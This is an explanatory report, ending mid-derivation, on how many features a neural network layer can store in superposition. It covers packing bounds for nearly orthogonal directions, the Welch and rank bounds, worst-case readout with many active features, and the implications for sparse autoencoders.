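# What limits how many features a neural network can store: packing bounds, sparsity and nonlinear readout

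## What does it mean for a layer to hold more features than it has dimensions?

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. If the list has d numbers, it can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Researchers try to describe that point in terms of features, which are properties of the input, such as the text being legal prose or a bracket still being open. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so if more than d features each have their own direction, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

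Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. To explain polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated things, they pointed to two results from mathematics. The first is that the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d. The second, from compressed sensing, is that a long vector can often be recovered from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The exponential count has become the usual explanation of how a few thousand dimensions could hold millions of features, but it omits the important condition that most entries are zero.

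The layer of most interest here is the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the running sum of a token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the sum through a linear map and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This is a reason to expect superposition there, but the number of neurons is not a count of features, since many neurons may write much the same thing.

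### Features as directions

The mathematics starts from an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. In the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, zᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input and aᵢ is its representation vector, the direction along which the network writes it. With m features, the layer holds

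h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Several findings support this picture. With word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Simple linear classifiers can extract many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations can shift a model's behaviour predictably. These findings don't show that a whole layer decomposes so neatly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions.

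The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used the last, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Capacity bounds take m features as given, so they don't require a definition, but anyone who applies a bound to a trained model has to choose one.

Superposition depends on the directions that represent features in the layer's activation space. If a layer of two neurons stores two features, one on each neuron, and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence of superposition.

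### Reading one feature back

To read feature i, a later layer can take the inner product of h with a probe vector bᵢ. Substituting the sum for h and splitting off the term for feature i gives the readout equation:

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

If we scale the probe so that ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = 1, the readout is the feature's own value plus interference, which is a sum over the other active features. Each term in the sum is another feature's value multiplied by the overlap between that feature's representation vector and the probe for i. The terms can be positive or negative, so each can raise or lower the readout.

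*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a small example in which five unit vectors in a plane point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose two neighbouring features are active with value 1, and each feature's own direction is its probe. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, so the readout of either feature is 1.31 instead of 1. If the two active features are two corners apart, the cosine is −0.81 and the readout falls to 0.19.

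When m exceeds d, no choice of probes can remove interference for every feature at once. The overlaps ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix. With no interference, this would be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But the matrix equals BᵀA, where the columns of A are the representation vectors and the columns of B are the probe vectors. A and B each have d rows, so their product has rank at most d, which is less than m.

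Individual features can still avoid interference. Garg and colleagues draw a "cat" vector and a "happy" vector that point in partly the same direction, with a cat probe at right angles to the happy vector and a happy probe at right angles to the cat vector, so both readouts are perfect. The overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's representation vector has to be small, but the two representation vectors may overlap a good deal.

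Many calculations nevertheless assume the simplest arrangement, where each feature has a single unit vector that serves as both. The coherence of the set, μ, is the largest absolute inner product between any two of these vectors.

Coherence measures the largest overlap between any two features, but the interference in a feature's readout is the sum of its overlaps with all the other active features. If k features are active, this sum has k terms for an inactive feature and k − 1 for an active one. A hundred overlaps of 0.01, all positive, add up to 1, which is as much as a fully active feature contributes to its own readout. If the signs are mixed, most of the sum cancels. Sparsity limits interference because fewer active features add fewer terms to the sum. Some results assume that at most k features are active on any input. Others assume that each of the m features is active with probability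 p, so the number active varies from input to input around an average of mp.

### One step or several

A one-step readout is the inner product above, possibly followed by a bias and a threshold or a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A single neuron in the next layer can compute it. An iterative decoder works out all the active features jointly. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for instance, finds the direction that best matches h, fits its coefficient, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left, refitting the coefficients of all the directions chosen so far at each round. Basis pursuit picks, from all the sets of feature values that would produce h exactly, the one with the smallest total absolute value. Both procedures use all the directions, and both can remove interference that a one-step readout can't.

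Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which a layer stores features as directions, from linear accessibility, in which a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in one step. The first does not guarantee the second, because recovering the features accurately may require an iterative decoder. Elhage and colleagues treated one-step selection as a benefit of linear representation.

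The distinction also applies to the main instrument for finding features in real models, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function that leaves most of the results at zero. A decoder multiplies each nonzero result by a learned direction and adds up the products to rebuild the activation vector. There are many more learned directions than d. Training penalises the reconstruction error together with some measure of how many entries are active. *Gemma Scope 2* calls the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself is supposed to have. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents, so that number is not a count of the model's features.

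Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, classifies standard SAE encoders as one-step readouts. If that is right, a layer may hold a feature that the SAE's output does not show correctly because only an iterative decoder can recover it.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network in which to watch superposition happen. Its input x is a list of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and m columns compresses the list to

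h = Wx,

so the columns of W are the representation vectors. The network then tries to restore the original list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here b is a list of biases, one per feature, and not a probe. Because the output step reuses W, every feature's probe is its own representation vector. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where Iᵢ says how much an error on feature i costs. A comparison model leaves out the ReLU. It stores only the d most important features, while the ReLU version stores more than d once the features are sparse enough.

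In this simplified set-up, the features are synthetic and, in the basic version, independent of one another, and the network only has to reproduce its input. The authors thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. But the model does provide a case where the features, their directions and the penalty for each error are all known.

### Three counts under one name

The literature uses "capacity" for several different quantities; Shi and colleagues list seven. Three of them matter most for how many features a layer can hold.

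The packing count is the largest number of directions, or unit vectors, that fit in d dimensions if no two may overlap by more than a set amount. It depends only on d and the allowed overlap, not on the inputs or a decoder.

The number of features whose values can be recovered from a layer can depend on which combinations of features may occur, how large their values are, what decoder reads them and how much error is tolerable. We therefore have to specify all four.

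Later layers must also be able to compute with the stored features, combining them into new ones. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that stores m binary features and must support a separate readout of "both i and j are active" for every pair. With a million stored features, that is about 500 billion readouts. Garg and colleagues also note that a next layer with a few thousand neurons has only a few thousand probes, however many features it could in principle read.

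A bound on one of these counts need not bound the others. For example, features can be impossible to recover even when their directions are well packed. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are spread as well as three directions in a plane can be. But they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same h as an input with none. Shi and colleagues conclude that no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The pentagon has the same defect when all five features are equally active.

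Representation vectors that point in similar directions don't prove that a layer has low capacity, either. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal vectors, then add one shared vector to every representation vector and a second shared vector to every probe. The representation vectors now point in almost the same direction, but one-step readout still works for sparse inputs. The construction still relies on the original nearly orthogonal vectors, so it doesn't entirely avoid the geometric limits on packing. Similar directions are proof of low capacity only if the representation vectors and probes are also known to have lengths close to 1, because different features must then have nearly orthogonal directions for the readout to work.

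### The claim, and an example to test it on

This report examines the claim that the packing count is only a loose upper limit on the number of usable features. According to this claim, the usable number depends on how many features are active at once, how the network reads them, how much each one matters and which ones occur together. But if only one feature is ever active, with value 1, and the network reads each feature with that feature's own unit vector, then interference is a single inner product, and all features whose directions overlap by less than the permitted error can be read. In that case the packing count equals the number of usable features, so any gap between the two must appear as k, the number of features active at once, grows.

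The calculations below assume a layer that stores m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active on a given input, each with value 1. If all features are equally common, each is active with probability p = 1/10,000. Readout errors must stay below 0.5 so that a threshold at 0.5 can separate active features from inactive ones. Some calculations solve for the width the layer would need, and those that start from a given width use d = 4,096.

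A worst-case guarantee for this layer would have to hold for every set of 100 active features, of which there are about 10⁴⁴². A typical-case guarantee only has to hold with high probability when the inputs or directions are drawn from a stated distribution.

The numbers are similar in scale to those of real dictionaries. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained SAEs with about 64,000 latents, either 50 or 100 of them active per token, on the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3-8B. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such dictionaries, lists one for Google's Gemma 2 2B with 1,048,576 latents and an average of about 107 active. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports 2.1 million latents and 64 active. These figures do not measure m or k for any model, because the people who trained the dictionaries chose the number of latents and set the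 number active, either directly or through a penalty.

The least realistic assumption is that every active feature has a value of 1. Vompa makes the same assumption in most of his simulations, but finds that in language models activation strengths fall steeply from the strongest feature to the weakest. Interference of 0.3 is harmless to a feature with value 1 but swamps one with value 0.2.

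## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space?

When only one feature is active at a time, a network can use as many features as there are nearly orthogonal directions in its space. Elhage and colleagues put this number at exp(d) for d dimensions, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. They count vectors as "almost orthogonal" if every pair has a cosine similarity below some ε. For d = 4,096, exp(d) has 1,779 digits. The exponent that mathematicians can prove is far smaller because it includes a factor of ε².

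### Random sign vectors

The simplest proof picks the directions at random. Garg and colleagues give it for vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, with a fair coin flip deciding each sign. Every such vector has length 1. The inner product of two of them is an average of d independent random signs, so most of it cancels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

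Pr[ |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| > μ ] ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs, a step known as the union bound. The probability of failure is therefore less than

m² exp(−dμ²/2).

If this expression is at most 1, some outcome of the coin flips must produce no bad pair at all. Solving for m gives

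m = exp(dμ²/4).

The argument only proves that such a set exists. But with a tenth as many vectors, a random draw fails less than 1 percent of the time.

For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at μ = 0.2, because doubling the permitted overlap quadruples the exponent. At μ = 0.05 it gives only 13, which is useless because 4,096 directions fit at exact right angles. Random vectors are guaranteed to outnumber an orthogonal basis only when μ exceeds about 0.09. The count grows exponentially with width, but slowly. At μ = 0.1, doubling the count takes 277 extra dimensions.

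Even these figures depend on the method of proof. The union bound requires every pair in the random set to be nearly orthogonal. A better method draws extra vectors, then discards one from each pair that fails this test. If the initial draw has ½ exp(dμ²/2) vectors, the expected number of failing pairs is less than half the number of vectors, so on average at least ¼ exp(dμ²/2) vectors remain. For d = 4,096, the two arguments guarantee the following numbers of directions.

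| Permitted overlap μ | Smallest angle | Keeping the whole draw | Discarding bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° | 13 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 28,000 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 0.2 | 78° | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.3 | 73° | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁷⁹ |

At μ = 0.1, discarding the bad pairs raises the count about 7,000-fold. But with the number of directions fixed at a million, as in the running example, it only lowers the guaranteed coherence from 0.116 to 0.086. The count is extremely sensitive to the tolerance, so it is more informative to ask how much a million directions must overlap than how many directions fit.

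The tolerance μ is a choice that geometry doesn't determine. It depends on the permitted readout error and on how many active features contribute to that error. For example, a guarantee for every set of k features can use μ = ε/k, where ε is the permitted error.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument

The lemma that Elhage and colleagues cite concerns distances. Given any N points, a linear map can place them in d dimensions while changing each squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that d exceeds a constant times ln N/ε². To get directions out of this, start with N unit vectors at right angles in an N-dimensional space and add the origin as one more point. Distances from the origin are lengths, so after the mapping every vector still has a length near 1. The squared distance between any two vectors starts at 2 and stays near 2. Since

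⟨u, v⟩ = ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²),

the inner product of any two mapped vectors is at most 2ε in size. The result is N nearly orthogonal directions in d dimensions, with N exponential in dε².

This derivation gives the right form, but its number is far too low at the widths of real models. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) works it through for 768 dimensions, the width of the small version of GPT-2, using 8 as the constant. At a permitted overlap of one third, the lemma guarantees 13 directions, while the random sign vectors above give about 1.8 billion. The lemma guarantees so few because it preserves the distances in any set of points, which is much more than nearly orthogonal directions require.

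### Upper limits on the count

The arguments so far give lower bounds on how many directions fit. We can get an upper bound by comparing areas. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, we can draw a cap on the unit sphere around each direction and another around its opposite, each with a radius of half the smallest permitted angle, and no two caps will intersect. The number of directions therefore can't exceed the sphere's area divided by the area of two caps. For 4,096 dimensions and μ = 0.1, Luisto calculates a ceiling of 6.6 × 10⁷¹¹. This bound is very loose, because caps that don't intersect leave almost all of a high-dimensional sphere uncovered. For directions at exact right angles, the same method gives about 10⁶¹⁸, although the true maximum is 4,096. In 768 dimensions it allows about 10¹³⁴ directions at μ = 0.1, while Luisto estimates that people can actually construct between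 a thousand and a hundred thousand.

Arguments from matrix rank do much better. The shortest leads to the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues derive as follows. Collect the inner products of m unit vectors in an m × m matrix G. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Its rank is at most d, so at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest possible sum when the numbers are equal, which here makes the sum of squares at least m²/d. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in G. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

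Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d.

There are m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, so the mean squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). When m is much larger than d, this is about 1/d. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of the mean square, which gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √[(m − d)/(d(m − 1))].

Random sign vectors have an expected squared overlap of exactly 1/d, because that is the variance of an average of d random signs. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is only 0.4 percent above the minimum, so no other arrangement can reduce the mean squared overlap by much.

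A structured arrangement can still reduce the largest overlap between any two directions. For the running example, the Welch bound is 0.0156, well below the coherence of 0.116 guaranteed by the first random construction. In a smaller example, since 4,096 is a power of two, there is a Hadamard matrix of that size, which gives 4,096 mutually orthogonal sign vectors. Adding the 4,096 coordinate axes gives 8,192 directions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/64, or 0.0156, whereas the union-bound formula guarantees only one direction at that tolerance.

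The Welch bound also limits the number of directions at small tolerances. At μ = 0.01, it allows at most 6,936 directions in 4,096 dimensions, while the cap method allows about 10⁶²⁷. When μ is well below 1/√d, the number of directions stays close to the number of dimensions, so exponential growth needs a larger tolerance.

For those larger tolerances the relevant result is a theorem about matrices with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere, which Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, proves and applies to several fields. If no off-diagonal entry of an m × m matrix exceeds μ in size, and μ lies between 1/√m and ½, then

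rank ≥ c ln m / (μ² ln(1/μ)),

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Alon's proof raises every entry of the matrix to a power t. The ones on the diagonal stay as they are and the other entries shrink to at most μᵗ, while the rank grows to no more than the number of ways to choose t items from d with repetition. For a block of suitable size, the off-diagonal entries become so small that the argument behind the Welch bound forces the rank to be at least half the number of rows. Comparing the two limits on the rank gives the theorem.

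Since G has rank at most d, the number of directions is at most exp(C dμ² ln(1/μ)) for some constant C. Random vectors achieve an exponent proportional to dμ², so apart from constants, the two exponents differ only by the factor ln(1/μ). At μ = 0.1 that factor is 2.3, which raises the count to the power 2.3, but the bound still rules out an exponent close to d when μ is small. The theorem doesn't require G to be symmetric, so it also covers layers that write a feature along one vector and read it with another.

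All of these formulas depend only on the logarithm of the number of directions. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between a typical direction and any other is roughly √((2 ln m)/d). A more exact calculation gives about 0.16 for 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, and about 0.08 for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The wider space holds a hundred million times as many directions with half the overlap. If pairwise overlap were the only constraint, the width of a large model would hardly limit how many features it could store.

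### Separated pairs and their sums

The earlier example of three unit vectors at 120 degrees in a plane shows that pairwise overlaps don't determine how sums of directions behave. Every pair has an inner product of −½. Its absolute value equals the Welch bound for three vectors in two dimensions, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap.

Suppose each vector serves as its own probe and active features have value 1. When one feature is active, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and a threshold or a ReLU gives the right answer. When two are active, their readouts fall to ½ each, and the third is −1. When all three are active, the directions cancel and every readout is 0. Shi and colleagues note that the error then grows without limit as the value the three features share increases. These cases differ in how many features are active, but the directions, and therefore the packing count,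 are the same.

In the running example, the first random construction permits overlaps of up to 0.116 between a million directions. With 100 active features, the interference on an inactive one could be anywhere from zero, if the overlaps cancel, to 11.6, if they all have the maximum size and the same sign. The permitted error is 0.5. A limit on pairwise overlap doesn't determine where in that range the interference falls for a particular input. This is the main reason we can't work out how many features a layer can use from the packing count alone.

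Sums cause problems even for a single feature if it needs more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, each of which takes up a plane. To pack such features, they require every unit vector in one feature's subspace to have an inner product of at most μ with every unit vector in another's.

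Their construction divides a large set of nearly orthogonal vectors into groups of s, where s is the dimension of each feature. Any vector in a group's subspace is a weighted sum of s vectors. To bound the inner product of two such sums, the proof assumes that all the overlaps add up, so individual vectors can overlap by at most about μ/s. This gives about (1/s) exp(C dμ²/s²) features, which is still exponential in d, but with an exponent smaller by a factor of s².

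The loss is severe at realistic widths. With random sign vectors as the starting set, 4,096 dimensions and μ = 0.2, the construction yields about 600 planes, compared with 6 × 10¹⁷ single directions. That is fewer than the 2,048 planes that fit at exact right angles. The figure is low because of the cautious assumption in the proof, and is not a limit on how many planes fit. Engels and colleagues derive an upper limit in which d merely becomes d − s. They acknowledge the large gap between the two bounds and add that the effect on a real model is likely to be milder, since many of its features may have only one or a few dimensions. They argue that if the lower bound is close to the truth, models would be under strong pressure to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

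### The count in interpretability research

Elhage and colleagues did not present the exponential count as sufficient. Directly after it, they named two things that make interference less harmful: sparsity, and a nonlinear activation function that can filter out small amounts of noise. They mentioned the tolerance beside exp(d) but left it out of the exponent.

Statements from 2026 are more careful. *Math for AI safety* gives the count as at least e^(cε²d), for some positive constant c, so the exponent includes the tolerance ε. It treats recovery of a stored signal as a separate result, which requires that only a few directions be active at once. Garg and colleagues still conclude that neurons can store exponentially many features, using the random construction described above, but their conclusion holds for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error. When they allow for k active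 features, the exponent shrinks by a factor of k².

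## What can be guaranteed for every combination of active features?

A worst-case guarantee has to allow for the least favourable set of active features. Suppose each feature has a unit vector that doubles as its probe, no two vectors overlap by more than μ, and feature values lie between −1 and 1. Each active feature then adds at most μ to the interference on any other feature, so k active features add at most kμ. The readout therefore works for every combination of k features if kμ is below the permitted error ε, or

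μ < ε/k.

Garg and colleagues prove their upper bound on the necessary width this way. The random sign vectors of the previous section need a width proportional to ln m/μ². With μ = ε/k, the width is of order

k² ln m / ε².

The factor of k² appears because the permitted overlap is proportional to 1/k and the required width grows as the inverse square of the overlap.

Solving for m instead gives exp(dε²/4k²) features. For 4,096 dimensions and a permitted error of 0.5, that is about 10¹¹¹ features if one is active at a time, 6 × 10²⁷ if two are, 28,000 if five are and 13 if ten are. For any fixed k, the count still grows exponentially with d, because k only divides the exponent. But with ten active features, a 4,096-dimensional layer is too narrow to benefit from that growth, and giving each feature its own dimension would store 4,096 features rather than 13.

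### A million features with a hundred active

In the running example k is 100 and ε is 0.5, so μ must be 0.005. To get a suitable set of random sign vectors with a failure chance of at most δ, the formula of Garg and colleagues gives

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

With a 1 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 2.6 million dimensions for one million features. A layer that wide could give every feature its own dimension, with no interference, and leave more than half its dimensions unused. Discarding bad pairs from a larger draw lowers the width to 1.2 million, which is still more than the one million dimensions needed to give each feature its own.

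The required width is this large partly because the kμ bound treats every overlap as if it had the maximum size and the same sign. For random sign vectors, we can bound the sum of the overlaps directly. The interference on one feature from a given set of k others is a sum of kd random signs divided by d, and by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). There are about 10⁴⁴⁸ ways to choose one feature and 100 others. A width of about 830,000 is enough to keep the sum of their failure probabilities to 1 percent, the same failure chance as before. This is a third of the earlier figure, but the width still grows roughly as k² because the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly proportional to k.

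If we choose the coherence tolerance without regard to k, a hundred small overlaps can add up to far more than the permitted error. Cutting the tolerance to ε/k prevents this, but for random directions it requires three times the width needed to keep the summed overlaps within that error.

### Better directions than random ones

Structured sets of directions do much better than random ones in this range. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) studies families of bases derived from Kerdock codes, a type of error-correcting code. Each basis consists of N directions at right angles to each other, and any two directions from different bases overlap by exactly 1/√N. When N is 4, 16, 64 or any higher power of 4, there are N/2 + 1 such bases.

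For N = 65,536 the overlap is 1/256, or 0.0039, so a hundred active features can't produce interference above 0.39. Sixteen of the 32,769 bases contain more than a million directions. A layer of this width can therefore meet the worst-case requirement of the running example, with a fortieth of the width that the random construction needs. The same design exists for 4,096 dimensions, where it has 8.4 million directions with overlaps of at most 1/64. The guarantee then holds for up to 31 active features, compared with four for the first random construction, which has a million features.

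The Welch bound limits how much further the width could fall. A million unit vectors can't have a coherence of 0.005 in fewer than about 38,000 dimensions. As Shi and colleagues point out, this limits what the kμ argument can prove, but doesn't by itself show that every readout fails at smaller widths. A single overlap slightly above 0.005 doesn't make a readout fail if the others are smaller.

Turning the bound into a real minimum requires a version for sums, which the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives for small k. For some feature, the k largest overlaps, ignoring signs, must add up to at least k times the Welch bound. By the rank argument in the previous section, some feature's squared overlaps total at least (m − d)/d. If k is less than √(m − 1), which is about 1,000 here, the sum of the k largest overlaps for a given total is smallest when all m − 1 overlaps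 are equal in size. If active features can have the value −1 as well as 1, some input makes all k of these overlaps push the readout the same way. Below about 38,000 dimensions, then, no set of a million unit directions, each used as its own readout, can keep every error under 0.5.

Because μ can't fall much below 1/√d when m is much larger than d, the condition kμ < ε limits k to about ε√d. Researchers in compressed sensing call this the square-root bottleneck. They usually want a set of directions to have the restricted isometry property (RIP), which means that any weighted sum of a few directions has nearly the length it would have if they were at right angles. This property guarantees that certain iterative decoders work. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) explains that a proof based on coherence works only up to k of order √d because it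 ignores cancellation between overlaps. Random matrices have the property for much larger k. Explicit designs are harder to find. *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems* (2010) gave one that has the property for k slightly above order √d, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists it as the only construction to do so without an unproved assumption.

The square-root bound is therefore a weakness of the proof for iterative decoders, but it is close to the true limit for one-step readout. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions and values between −1 and 1, the Kerdock directions work for every combination of 31 active features. The bound on sums shows that no set of unit directions works for every combination of 33 when each feature is read out along its own direction.

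### Separate probes

Could a layer do better if each feature had a probe different from its representation vector? Garg and colleagues compare the widths needed for linear representation and linear accessibility. They write the activation vector as h = Az, where the columns of A are the representation vectors and z is any list of m values between −1 and 1 with at most k of them nonzero. If any function may recover z from h, as linear representation allows, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough, for instance with basis pursuit. Linear accessibility requires a matrix B of probe vectors such that

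|(BᵀAz)ᵢ − zᵢ| < ε for every feature i and every such z.

For this requirement they prove that the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(m/k),

whichever A and B are used. The constant depends on ε. The nearly quadratic growth with k therefore isn't a side effect of reading features with their own directions, or of using coherence in the proof.

The proof concerns the matrix C = BᵀA. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount that feature j, at value 1, adds to the readout of feature i, and its rank is at most d. Garg and colleagues suppose that d is below the bound and derive a contradiction:

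1. When feature i is active alone with value 1, its readout must be within ε of 1. Every diagonal entry of C is therefore greater than 1 − ε.
2. Choose any r = m/(4k + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns of C. The smaller matrix also has rank at most d. By Alon's theorem on matrices with small off-diagonal entries, this rank is too low for all those entries to be small, so at least one of them exceeds ε/k in size.
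3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature, and join two points if either feature's probe overlaps the other's representation vector by more than ε/k. By step 2, every group of r points contains a joined pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many lines a graph needs to have this property, shows that there are at least 2km joined pairs.
4. Each joined pair accounts for at least one large entry in C. Since C has m rows, some row must contain at least 2k large entries.
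5. At least k of those entries have the same sign. Activate the corresponding k features at value 1 and leave feature i inactive. Its readout should be within ε of zero, but it is larger than k × ε/k = ε, which is the contradiction.

Alon's theorem has to apply to every group of r features. Turán's theorem then shows that large entries are common, so some row must contain many of them. Applying Alon's theorem just to the whole matrix would prove only that one large entry exists, and a single overlap just above ε/k causes no error.

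The upper bound k² log m and this lower bound differ by a factor of about log k. When k is large, at least part of that gap comes from the random construction. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (2012) gives an upper bound for nearly orthogonal directions. With an overlap of ε/k, this bound grows as k² times the smaller of log m and (log m/log k)². If m is a fixed power of k, (log m/log k)² is constant, so the width grows as k², which matches the lower bound. The width also grows as k² for the Kerdock directions.

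The running example falls outside the range of Garg and colleagues' theorem. They require ε to exceed √5 k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.2 here, because they are mainly interested in values of k around log m, which is only 14 for a million features. The rank argument behind the Welch bound does cover the example. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) states a version that assumes only that a matrix has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal, so it also applies to C once we divide each row by its diagonal entry. For values between −1 and 1, the minimum width is again about 38,000, and separate probes lower it by only 2 percent.

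Separate probes can help more when some inputs are more likely than others. In signal processing, these probes are called sensing dictionaries. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) designs them from the known distribution of active sets. This improves the average performance of one-step thresholding, but it does not aim to protect against the worst set.

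Group testing, where a laboratory pools samples to find k infected people among n with as few tests as possible, has almost the same pair of bounds. *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) states that when all tests are fixed in advance and must identify every possible set of k people, order k² log(n/k) tests are enough and at least order k² log n/log k are necessary. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) relates this requirement to an adversary who sees the test design before choosing who is infected. For a network layer, the corresponding adversary would know every direction and probe and pick the most damaging set of a hundred features. Requiring correct readout against such an adversary is sensible for inputs designed to cause errors, but very demanding for ordinary text.

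### Biases and activation functions

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the readout doesn't change the order of the worst-case bound when features are binary (0 if absent, 1 if present). Each feature may have its own threshold tᵢ, and its readout must exceed tᵢ exactly when the feature is active, for every combination of at most k active features. The readout no longer has to be close to 0 or 1, but for k below √m, the width must still be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

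The proof is nearly the same as before, with overlaps of 1/k in place of ε/k. We can rescale each probe so that its readout is 1 when its feature is active alone, which means the threshold must be below 1. If k other features are active and each has a positive overlap of more than 1/k with the probe, the readout exceeds 1, and therefore the threshold, even though the probe's feature is absent.

A bias only moves the threshold. An increasing activation function preserves the order of its inputs, so it can separate active from inactive cases only if the inner product already separates them. The same reasoning applies to a ReLU neuron that must give a positive output exactly when its feature is active.

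The rank argument also gives a minimum number of dimensions for the running example, where every active feature has value 1. This minimum is lower than 38,000 because overlaps of opposite sign now partly cancel. With the probes rescaled as above, the positive overlaps from any k features must not lift an inactive feature above its threshold, and the negative overlaps from any k − 1 features must not pull an active one below it. For each feature, the sizes of the largest possible positive and negative contributions must therefore add up to less than 1, which is impossible below about 9,700 dimensions. If one neuron reads each feature, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can't satisfy the worst-case requirement for a hundred active features, whatever directions, probes, biases and increasing activation functions we choose.

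| Basis for the figure | Dimensions for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|
| Random sign vectors with overlaps below 0.005 | 2,600,000 |
| One dimension per feature | 1,000,000 |
| Random sign vectors, with sums bounded directly | 830,000 |
| Directions from Kerdock codes | 65,536 |
| Minimum when active values may be −1 or 1 | 38,000 |
| Minimum when all active values are 1 | 9,700 |

The theorem on thresholds concerns only the width's order of growth, so a well-chosen bias could still reduce the width by a constant factor. It also assumes that no feature is ever misread. If a few wrong readouts are acceptable, or if errors matter only on average, as in the training loss of the 2022 toy model, a network could need fewer dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover activation functions that rise and then fall, or decoders with more than one layer. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders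 for later work.

### Nearly parallel representation vectors

None of these bounds can be applied to separate probes by measuring only the overlaps among representation vectors. In the construction mentioned earlier, where all the representation vectors share a component, Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ, a\* and b\* and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

The overlap between the probe for feature i and the representation vector of feature j is then

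⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩ + λ⟨cᵢ, a\*⟩ + λ⟨b\*, cⱼ⟩ + λ²⟨b\*, a\*⟩.

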